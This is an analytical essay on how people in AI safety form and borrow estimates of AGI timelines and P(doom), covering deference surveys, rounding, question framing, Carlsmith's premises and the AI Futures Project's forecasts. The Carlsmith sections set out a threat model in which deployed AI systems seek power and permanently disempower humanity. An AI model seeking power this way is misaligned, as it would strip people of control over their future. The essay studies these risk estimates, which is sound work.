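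A plain count gives a respondent's first and third choices equal weight, so Clarke also computed a score that gave a source 3 points for each respondent who ranked it first, 2 for second and 1 for third. The order changed a little, but the same two answers stayed well ahead, followed by the same four people, so the top answers were not just popular third choices.

Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had similar assumptions and arguments, so a respondent who listed all three had consulted something closer to one source than to three. To allow for this, Clarke put those three people in one group with "Bioanchors", the framework from Cotra's report on timelines. A second group contained Yudkowsky and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kokotajlo and "myself" each stood alone, and everything else went into a remainder. Clarke acknowledged that other groupings were equally possible. The choice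 greatly affects how many independent sources the community appears to have, because the five people who dominate the list fall into only three schools of thought under this grouping, alongside whatever the respondents had worked out for themselves.

This fits the guess about ten people fairly well, although Clarke had expected less variety in the names. There may also be more deference than the answers show. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular authorities were deferring to people in the main groups, so respondents who named them would be relying indirectly on Cotra or Yudkowsky. One reader of the original post had hoped the survey would reveal some "deference cycles", in which A relies on B and B relies on A. Anonymous answers can't reveal these cycles, because nobody knows whether B filled in the form.

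The respondents made little use of two sources that look more neutral than any individual: Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, and a series of surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Clarke was pleased that they relied little on either. Many of the researchers in Grace's surveys seemed to hold inconsistent views, and forecasting AGI is not part of their job. But a commenter, Vasco Grilo, noted that the research group Epoch had given more weight to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and less to Cotra.

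Clarke concluded from the list as a whole that someone who talked to lots of people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than Clarke had expected. This is perhaps the result that should worry the community most.

The survey supports only cautious conclusions. Its 91 respondents chose to take part, many of them presumably because a post about deference interested them, and Clarke doubted that they represented even the users of the two forums. They didn't give reasons for their choices or say how much they relied on each person, so someone who relied almost entirely on Cotra could submit the same list as someone who gave equal weight to her and two others. Most importantly here, nobody asked them about catastrophe, on which they may have formed their own views.

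### What "myself" means

"Myself" was a popular answer, and Clarke had expected fewer people to give it. This may be a good sign for independence, but it is hard to tell, because respondents must have differed on how much effort someone has to put into examining an argument before the conclusion counts as their own. Clarke raised this question but had no answer.

Clarke thought that people who had inside views might have been keener to respond, "because it's cool to say you have inside views". A commenter, jtm, added that anonymity would not remove the temptation to claim one, since it is uncomfortable to admit even to oneself that one has no view of one's own. The commenter suggested that one might read the results as showing whom people claim to defer to.

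One respondent reconsidered their answer after seeing the results. They couldn't remember whether they had put "inside view", but it sounded like something they would say. On reflection, they had at the time been confused, had some objections to other people's methods, and had weighted other people's forecasts in a rough and unprincipled way. Their intuitions had come at least as much from spending time around a group and picking up its beliefs as from evaluating evidence. Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years had strongly influenced their view, though they would have given both less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. They had picked up the dates from the people around them, who turned out to be relying on the same few forecasters.

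This is a single, unusually honest account, but it describes a kind of influence that no question about deference can detect. The respondent absorbed Cotra's dates without deciding to trust her, and despite disagreeing with her methods. People who misjudge how independent their views are probably mostly overestimate it, because few people who worked something out alone believe they copied it. The true share of independent views on timelines in 2022 was therefore probably smaller than the survey suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

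### Reference points in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, and no published survey has asked people whom they defer to on P(doom). The only evidence of whom the community now listens to is indirect.

Kokotajlo has become more prominent. He left OpenAI and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) said his name had come up repeatedly over the previous year in discussions of AGI and human extinction. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has a large following among people who want to work on AI safety. Alongside its *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, it recommends episodes of its podcast with Kokotajlo and Karnofsky, who both ranked high in the 2022 survey, and with several people who did not, including Beth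 Barnes, Ryan Greenblatt and Toby Ord. Listeners may not believe the people recommended, so the list shows at most whose arguments a newcomer is likely to hear first.

People also cite forecasters without adopting their forecasts. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) used Kokotajlo's uncertainty as an example to argue that nobody should be confident about dates. People think of Kokotajlo as expecting AGI very soon, but he gave only a 28% chance that AI would transform the world during the current US presidential term, and 35% for the next. Ord reached his own broad forecast by argument.

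The forecasters at the top of the list also defer to each other. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, gives an unusually detailed example. One of its methods starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. Kokotajlo put this at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 would keep doubling until the uplift reached 20, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of deference to his colleague Eli Lifland and to Greenblatt, who both had a sense that the doubling was slower.

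The effect is easy to work out. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, and

$$\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$$

doublings take about 21 months at his rate and 15 at the rate from the staff surveys. In this simple version of the model, then, trust in two colleagues postpones the result by about half a year. A private estimate from Greenblatt was also among the evidence for the starting value of 2. There is nothing wrong with any of this, and the authors stated it openly. But a reader who counted Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt as three separate witnesses would be counting some of the same judgment more than once.

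Some people now try to keep deference out of the estimates they publish. A commenter on Ord's post gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The commenter explained in a footnote that these figures were close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, and that they reported them "to avoid deference cascades". Allowing for other people's views would have made the forecast somewhat broader and its median later. The commenter admitted that their view was not fully independent, since it had grown out of conversations with a wide range of people.

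All of this concerns timelines. For P(doom), the most visible reference points of 2026 came from the news. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that got more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) listed Hubinger's number with three others: 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, though Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", not for extinction. These were probably the first such estimates that millions of people saw.

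### Deferring about catastrophe itself

A handful of people have described how deference entered their own view of the danger. One commenter on Clarke's 2022 post had read Yudkowsky's series of essays, the Sequences, in 2014 and 2015, and its account of how an AI could turn out hostile to human interests had seemed to make sense. Even so, the commenter wrote, "I was mostly deferring to Eliezer on it", having noticed how much smarter he was on these matters. To other people, the commenter would have seemed persuaded by the arguments, and the commenter may have thought so too at the time.

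The fullest account comes from a member of staff at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity in reply to Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). Sempere felt uneasy about estimates as high as 80% by 2070 and blamed them partly on problems in how the community forms its beliefs. The staff member agreed with much of this and said their own estimate already accounted for such worries. They had listened to people who knew a great deal about AI and were very worried, found their arguments fairly persuasive, and arrived at a probability lower than those people's but still substantial. They then lowered that probability because of the kinds of problems Sempere had described, and ended up near 5%. They called this deferring "at a discount".

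Discounting estimates this way is sensible if one considers the source well informed but biased, but the staff member saw a problem with it. If listeners halve whatever they hear, a researcher who wants to convince them that the risk is 40% has to say 80%. Listeners who notice will discount more steeply, and the stated numbers will no longer show what researchers believe. Another participant in the discussion accepted that this incentive to exaggerate could exist but had not seen anyone act on it.

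Someone else in the thread doubted that 5% came from a calculation like this. They argued that estimates should range over several orders of magnitude, given how little anyone knows, yet hardly anybody says 0.1%. Perhaps people say 5% when they mean that they can't rule it out. If so, the discount may be partly a way to justify, after the fact, a number they would have given anyway. The staff member's description is too detailed to dismiss on those grounds, but it gives a figure only for the last step, so nobody can check how large the discount was.

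Deference can also lower an estimate. One LessWrong user found the arguments of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares compelling, but lowered their P(doom) by "30% maybe" because intelligent people disagreed with the two men. (From a starting point of 80%, that would mean either 56% or 50%, depending on whether it was 30% of the figure or 30 percentage points.) Hinton made a larger adjustment to account for people who were less worried. In these few accounts, deference raises some estimates and lowers others, depending on whose opinions a person started from and whose they then took into account.

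Other statements are too brief to classify. An interviewer told Jan Leike, who now helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, that the interviewer's own P(doom) was probably between 10% and 90%. Leike said he would probably give that range too, according to the list of quotations from If Anyone Builds It. He may have held this view for years, or he may have accepted the interviewer's range because it was convenient.

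Readers can count the same opinions twice if they don't know that an estimate already allows for them. Axios reported Hinton's 10 to 20% simply as his estimate, although he had already adjusted it for other people's opinions. Suppose a reader takes it for Hinton's independent impression and makes the same adjustment he did, because many experts are less worried. If we take Hinton's own view as 50% and his adjusted one as 15%, he divided the odds by almost 6. Dividing them by 6 again takes the reader from 15% to about 3%.

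## How similar the published numbers are

If most people in AI safety take their P(doom) from a few prominent thinkers, their figures should be close together. The best recent data come from the Summit on Existential Security, whose organisers asked attendees in February 2026 for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Of those who answered, 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full set from 5% to 95%. The most common ten-point range was 20–29%, but nine people put the risk at 70% or more.

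These people disagreed a lot, even though they go to the same retreat. The standard deviation of their answers, a common measure of spread, was 24 percentage points. It would have been about 29 if they had each picked a number between 0 and 100 at random.

Some of the disagreement came from attendees interpreting the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another expected most of the danger to come from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The question didn't mention AI, so that answer isn't strictly a P(doom). Nobody knows whether the attendees would have agreed more if they had all been estimating the same event.

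Attendees also gave dates for AGI, which the organisers defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The middle half of their answers for the year when AGI becomes 50% likely ran from 2031 to 2036. People with earlier dates tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. Even if every attendee had copied a timeline from Cotra or Kokotajlo, that would explain very little of the variation in their risk estimates.

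### Earlier surveys and a failed prediction

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and research centres in Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four replied. The second question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean 40%, and individual answers included 2% and 96%. This outcome is broader than extinction and has no deadline, so the closeness of 30% to the summit's 25% means little.

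The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI had a median answer of 70%, while those who named another employer had a median of 26%. People may have moved towards their colleagues' views, or pessimists may have gone to work at MIRI, but five people are too few to give much support to either explanation.

Bensinger, who had worked in the community for years, had expected more agreement. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to an outcome much like the one in his first question, which concerned too little technical safety research. Of the 19 researchers from those organisations who replied, 11 (58%) gave it more than 10%. He thought that the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that his original claim now looked doubtful.

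Another team had surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, many of them from the same organisations as Bensinger's respondents. Their median for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, a third of Bensinger's, although their question also covered deliberate misuse and should have produced higher answers. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in their survey worked at MIRI. The format also differed. Bensinger asked for a number, while the other team offered a menu that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger thought this would make low answers seem more normal. Pessimism among MIRI staff can't fully explain the gap, because the median among people from other named employers in Bensinger's survey was still 26%.

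One reader was surprised by how widely Bensinger's respondents disagreed, and suggested that future surveys ask for both independent impressions and all-things-considered views. The reader predicted that the all-things-considered views would be closer together. Asking for both would be the most direct test of deference on P(doom), but the summit organisers asked for only one number.

### Percentage points and powers of ten

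The summit answers look much more alike when compared by ratio. The upper quartile is 3.6 times the lower quartile, and the highest answer is 19 times the lowest. One needs another group's answers for comparison to judge whether this is close agreement.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months debating threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term questions. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who is sceptical of existential risk, later took the participants' raw answers on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and plotted them on a scale of powers of ten.

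The highest estimate among the 88 superforecasters was 100 billion times the lowest, even after titotal set aside those who answered exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but two were far lower. The 15 general existential-risk experts, who were probably the closest of the three groups to the AI safety community, gave the most similar estimates. These differed by a factor of 10 to 100, with essentially no outliers.

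The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.38%, so half of them are within 0.4 percentage points of each other, and a chart with a linear scale shows them as a single clump near zero. Within that clump, some superforecasters think extinction is thousands of times more likely than others do.

The next table shows how the apparent disagreement between two people depends on the measure. One measure compares odds, which treats probabilities near 0% and near 100% alike.

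| Two estimates | Difference in percentage points | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% and 0.1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 14% and 50% | 36 | 3.6 | 6 |
| 90% and 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 11 |

Ratios of probabilities make pessimists' estimates look similar. Estimates of a 90% and a 99% chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of only 1.1, although the first implies a chance of survival ten times as high as the second. Ratios also can't be very large when all of a group's estimates are fairly high. Every answer the summit organisers published was at least 5%, and none could exceed 100%, so no two could have differed by more than a factor of 20. Similarly, answers that are all below 1% will always look close together in percentage points.

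Which measure is better depends on the decision being made and on how people reach their figures. Someone deciding whether a small safety project is worth its cost may care a great deal whether the risk is 0.001% or 0.1%, while someone deciding whether to build the technology at all may care more about the difference between 10% and 60%. If people multiply the probabilities of several uncertain steps, independent estimates will differ by large factors. If they roughly rate their worry from 0 to 100, differences in points make more sense.

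The attendees did agree, by either measure, that the risk is at least several per cent. Half the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% or less, while none of the 59 attendees gave a figure that low for their broader question. Above 5%, the attendees' estimates varied widely. This pattern fits an information cascade over whether to be worried at all better than it fits everyone copying a particular number, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people who see almost no risk don't go to such a retreat.

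The same 15 experts who gave very similar estimates of extinction by 2100 disagreed widely about extinction by 2030, and the AI experts' answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. Very small probabilities leave more room for large ratios, which probably explains much of this spread. The experts may also have had less to copy, because people in this field often hear estimates for the century but rarely for the next few years. The two explanations are hard to separate with so few people.

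### What fifteen answers can show

Small groups tend to look more united than large ones because they are less likely to include anyone with unusual views. Suppose 5% of the people in a field hold an extreme opinion. A random sample of 15 has a 46% chance of including none of them, compared with 23% for a sample of 29 and about 1% for a sample of 88. The lack of outliers among the 15 existential-risk experts is therefore weak evidence that outliers are rare in their field, and comparing their full range with that of 88 superforecasters is a little unfair.

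Measures such as the standard deviation don't grow with the size of the sample in this way, but they are still imprecise. If the experts' answers follow a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the spread in the wider population could be anywhere from 27% smaller to 58% larger than the spread among 15 people. The median is also uncertain. If the 15 were drawn at random, the usual 95% range for the population's median would run from their fourth-lowest answer to their fourth-highest, which is roughly the middle half of the answers.

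These calculations assume a random sample, and none of the surveys used one. The summit organisers invited the attendees and published only the answers of people who agreed to it. More than 60% of the people Bensinger wrote to didn't reply. The data are good enough to rule out near-unanimity at the summit, but not to show that one group's estimates are slightly more clustered than another's.

### One in ten

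The estimates vary widely, but 10% appears to be a favourite. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next hundred years. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave "around 0.1" in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger gave ">10% within the next decade".

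Ord and Hubinger both give figures of about 10%, but Ord's covers a century and includes disasters that leave people alive, while Hubinger's covers ten years and counts only extinction. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% per century would be about 1% per decade, and 10% per decade would be 65% per century. The risk is unlikely to be constant, since most people who worry about AI expect the danger to peak when very capable systems arrive. Still, Hubinger is far more pessimistic about the next ten years than someone who spreads Ord's 10% evenly over a century. A listener who hears only the percentages could easily think that one estimate confirms the other.

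Neither Hinton nor Hubinger said he took the number from Ord. Hubinger's work at Anthropic gives him plenty of evidence of his own. People can also easily arrive at 10% independently, because it is a natural way to express a risk that is serious but not likely.

Much of the criticism that followed Hubinger's post was about where such figures come from. Axios' September explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), quoted the remark that people who state them are "just giving you their gut feeling". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argued that nobody has measured anything, so the public can't check the method and has to defer to the expert's reputation. She also rejected the idea that combining many experts' estimates makes them more reliable, because an average of baseless numbers is still baseless.

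She is right that an average can't contain information that nobody had. But she also treats the experts' wide disagreement as a sign that they are making their numbers up, and numbers copied from one another would have agreed more. The public estimates in her article's table range from "greater than 0%" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Disagreement this wide is some reassurance that the estimates are independent, but it is a stronger reason to doubt their accuracy, since at most one of these people can be close to the truth.

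Her article also contains a small example of how a number can lose its meaning when repeated. It quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates his claim as extinction "by 2030". The probability stayed at 10%, but the deadline became about six years earlier. A reader who saw only the second version would think Hubinger much more alarmed than he is.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) argued that people often make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and doubted that "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He was more interested in a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of forecasting accuracy. The project has AI systems forecast losses of different sizes from AI, starting with a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. The smaller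 losses can be observed, so they may eventually provide evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

Axios also offered a more charitable reading, that a 10% P(doom) inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The same 10% would sound quite different coming from the head of safety at an aircraft maker. If this reading is right, many people may say 10% because they share a convention for expressing doubt, without having adopted anyone's estimate.

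### How people round

People round probabilities on almost every subject. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, analysed twelve years of answers from a large American survey that asks older people for the percent chance of events such as living to 75 or losing their job. The answers clustered at multiples of ten and five, and other numbers were uncommon except near the ends of the scale. About half the respondents gave finer answers below 25% or above 75% than in the middle. Respondents also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in five.

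Rounding was even more common when the German central bank asked households about inflation. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, report that 92% of nearly 3,000 households used only multiples of five for their probabilities, and 71% used only multiples of ten. Respondents had to divide 100% between several ranges of inflation, which encourages round figures, and any range they left unused counted as zero, which is a round number.

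The bank then asked the households why they had rounded. Only 14% said they were uncertain about the answer, while 41% said the round number was what they actually expected and 24% wanted to keep their answer simple. Judging by the spread of their probabilities, those who cited uncertainty were no more uncertain about inflation than those who gave other reasons. This is some evidence against reading an estimate of 10% as "nobody knows", though German households' answers about inflation may not be a good guide to how AI researchers estimate the risk of extinction.

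A few people avoid round numbers on purpose. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives an estimate about five times the 3.38% that the same writer had published a little over a year earlier. An increase that large makes the two decimal places hard to take seriously, but figures this specific are unlikely to have been copied from someone else.

### Asking in odds

The way a question is asked can change estimates far more than rounding does. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to answer by completing the phrase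 "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. For AI it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000.

These people probably had no stable belief for either format to measure. They had probably never thought about the question and took their cue from the numbers in front of them. A percentage scale suggests answers between 1 and 99, so a person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may say 2%. The same person says one in several million when shown the lightning example.

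The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could be responsible. In an online discussion, one person thought the format was responsible, because people mostly see "1 in X" when they hear about lotteries and other remote chances. Another thought the examples had more effect, and proposed separating the two effects by giving one group rare examples in percentages and another group common examples in odds, such as a one in six chance of rolling a five.

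Nobody gave the odds version to the experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute that ran the tournament expected it to affect them less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's could still change an estimate by a factor of 600. People in AI safety almost always share their P(doom) estimates as percentages. This may keep their figures between 1% and 99%, making them look more alike when compared in powers of ten, even without any deference.

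### Testing for a borrowed number

If people round to tens, many will say 10% whether or not they have heard of Ord. The number who say 10% is therefore evidence about deference only when compared with the number expected from rounding alone.

Statisticians have dealt with this problem in other fields. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) recounts how researchers who studied smoking found that people tend to report how many cigarettes they smoke in multiples of 5, 10 or 20, and built models of both the true number and how people report it. Similar models could be built for P(doom) estimates.

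The first step is finding out how coarsely each person rounds. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) proposed inferring this from a person's answers to many questions. If Nadia answers 30 other questions entirely in multiples of ten, her P(doom) of 10% could stand for anything from 5% to 15%. If she often gives answers like 12% or 35%, her 10% is more precise. The other questions should be about subjects with no famous estimate to copy.

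The second step is to draw a smooth curve through everyone's P(doom) answers, leaving out those at 10%, as a guess at what people believe before they round. Write *F*(*x*, *y*) for the share of beliefs between *x*% and *y*%, and *a* with a subscript for the share of people who round to the nearest ten, five or one. The share who should say 10% is then

$$p_{10} = a_{10}\,F(5,15) + a_5\,F(7.5,12.5) + a_1\,F(9.5,10.5).$$

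Suppose half the people round to tens, 40% to fives and 10% to ones, and that the three intervals contain 20%, 10% and 2% of beliefs. Then

$$p_{10} = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.142.$$

In a group of 59, about eight people should say 10% through ordinary rounding. At least 14 would have to say it before the probability of seeing so many by chance fell below 5%. If three or four people had copied the figure from others, this test would probably miss them. A survey of several hundred people would be much better at detecting copying.

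The summit organisers published only a summary of the answers, so the test can't be run on their data. The summary still shows that 10% was not the dominant answer. A quarter of the answers were below about 14%, so at most about 15 of the 59 people said 10% or less, and the most common band was the twenties.

Bensinger printed the comments of 19 respondents next to their 38 answers, 26 of which are multiples of 5%. The rest include 12%, 48% and 73%, so at least some respondents were thinking in finer steps. These comments and his notes on identical answers imply that at least eight of the 44 people answered exactly 10% to the first question, and at least five answered 20%. With the invented proportions above, rounding alone would produce about six answers of 10% among 44 people, so eight is unremarkable.

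Four of those eight answered 5%, 12% or 15% on the second question, so they don't round everything to the nearest ten. By the method that Giustinelli and colleagues developed, their answers of 10% should mean something fairly close to 10%. But two answers per person are weak evidence of anyone's rounding habits. Both questions were also about AI risk, so the answers can't show how a person rounds on other subjects.

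Even a clear excess of answers at 10% would have two possible explanations. People might have adopted the figure from Ord or someone else, or they might use it for any danger they consider serious but unlikely. Asking them about other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, would help distinguish the two, because someone with a general habit would say 10% there too. The summit survey took place seven months before Hubinger's post made 10% famous, so the organisers could also repeat the question and see whether more people now choose it. But their attendees had heard the number for years, so it would be better to ask people who were about to enter the field in September 2026.

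## Shared arguments and models behind separate estimates

Counting the people who say 10% can reveal copied numbers, but not copied reasoning. Two people who work through the same argument may give its steps different probabilities and reach very different estimates. Their estimates are still linked because both omit anything the argument leaves out, and averaging them won't correct the omission.

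### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, makes an argument that many later estimates can be compared with. It considers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with faulty objectives seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith split this scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones held.

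| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
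| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

Carlsmith called this estimate highly unstable, and in a forum discussion he gave his range as 0.1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised the estimate to more than 10%. A moderate change of mind could produce a rise of that size, since raising only the two 40% premises to 57% would double the total.

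Carlsmith openly said that his estimate drew on other people's views from the start. His 65% for the first premise drew on recent investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. When a critic questioned his total, he named Toby Ord's 10% and two surveys with medians of 5% as the public estimates most salient to him. Someone who knows the usual answers could adjust six loosely defined probabilities until the product looks reasonable, without noticing. Nothing suggests that Carlsmith did this, but the format wouldn't have prevented it.

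### What the reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy sent the draft to philosophers, AI safety researchers and others. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked them for rough probabilities, on the grounds that even a rough number is clearer than a word like "plausible". Carlsmith (2021) published twelve of the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gave answers that multiplied out to 0.4%. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report as clear and well reasoned but thought 5% "much too low". The highest and lowest estimates therefore differ by a factor of more than 250,000, although everyone had read the same argument.

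Modest disagreements about single premises can produce very different estimates when the probabilities are multiplied. Six premises at 61% each would give Carlsmith's 5%. At 40% each they would give Garfinkel's 0.4%, so he could have reached a figure thirteen times lower without finding any one premise far-fetched. Thorstad's figure is harder to reach this way because each premise would need a probability of about 8%.

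The six premises don't determine the answer, but they may bias everyone's answer in the same direction. Garfinkel commented under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that his 0.4% had surprised him. He said he would have given a couple of per cent if asked directly for the overall probability, and he thought the number of steps might have biased his answer downwards.

Such a bias has two likely causes. First, people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose someone thinks two steps each have a 40% chance, but that the second would have an 80% chance if the first happened. The chance of both is 32%, but someone who forgets to adjust will say 16%. Second, people dislike giving very high probabilities. A commenter on the reviews pointed out that one could add ten trivial steps to any argument, and a forecaster too cautious to give any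 of them more than 99% would reduce the final estimate by about a tenth.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland thought the breakdown might bias Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards low estimates. He would have preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Under that framing, many things have to go right for humanity to be safe.

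Carlsmith recognized the problem and added an appendix with versions of the argument that have fewer premises or are phrased in terms of things going well. But he also argued that a person who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook how many things have to happen first. In a discussion of the draft, a commenter with forecasting experience noted that good forecasters often break questions down, because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. The commenter added that people can also reach too high an estimate by listing many routes to disaster that each seem fairly likely.

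It is hard to say which bias is larger. Either one would affect everyone who used the same breakdown, so it wouldn't show up as disagreement between them. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to 21 superforecasters and also asked whether the product of their probabilities differed from the estimate they would have given directly. Anyone who uses such a list of premises could make the same comparison.

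### What a list of steps leaves out

Catastrophe could happen in ways that don't fit the six premises. Somebody might release a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a less capable system might seek power. Carlsmith said his 5% was a lower bound for this reason. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

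Carlsmith also deliberately left out every danger except power-seeking AI. None of his premises covers the danger that humans will use AI to seize power, though 43 of the 59 people whose answers the organisers of the 2026 summit published wanted more effort on it. If that danger adds 3 percentage points to the true risk, everyone who equates his total with P(doom) will estimate about 3 points too low, whatever probabilities they chose, and their average will be too low by the same amount.

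Later writers have reused the structure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises. The review adds a claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training, but the two works did not arrive at the same path to catastrophe independently.

MIRI uses a different list. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI can far exceed human ability, that such AI will very probably pursue goals, that the goals will very probably be wrong, and that building it would then be lethal. They add that governments could still prevent this with aggressive enough policies. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers whether people would contain early failures and learn from them, which none of MIRI's four steps directly addresses. A newcomer's P(doom) may depend a good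 deal on which list she reads first, even if she thinks hard about every step on it.

### A forecast that many people use

People also share models, and the clearest recent example concerns timelines. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, the year its forecasters considered most likely, although their median dates were later. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts several times. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

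The forecasts have become reference points for other people's views. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* described which of their own views were closer to Kokotajlo's and which to Lifland's, then corrected the comparison after more thought. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the 2025 scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 412* that he still agreed with the group's forecasts apart from slight disagreements.

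The group's latest revision relied heavily on one report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the increase was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. All six authors now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason.

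They supported this with several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But at least two of these methods start from METR's estimate, and another extends a graph that Anthropic published about its own work. If METR has misjudged what is happening at Anthropic, several of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and so will the forecasts of everyone who relies on them.

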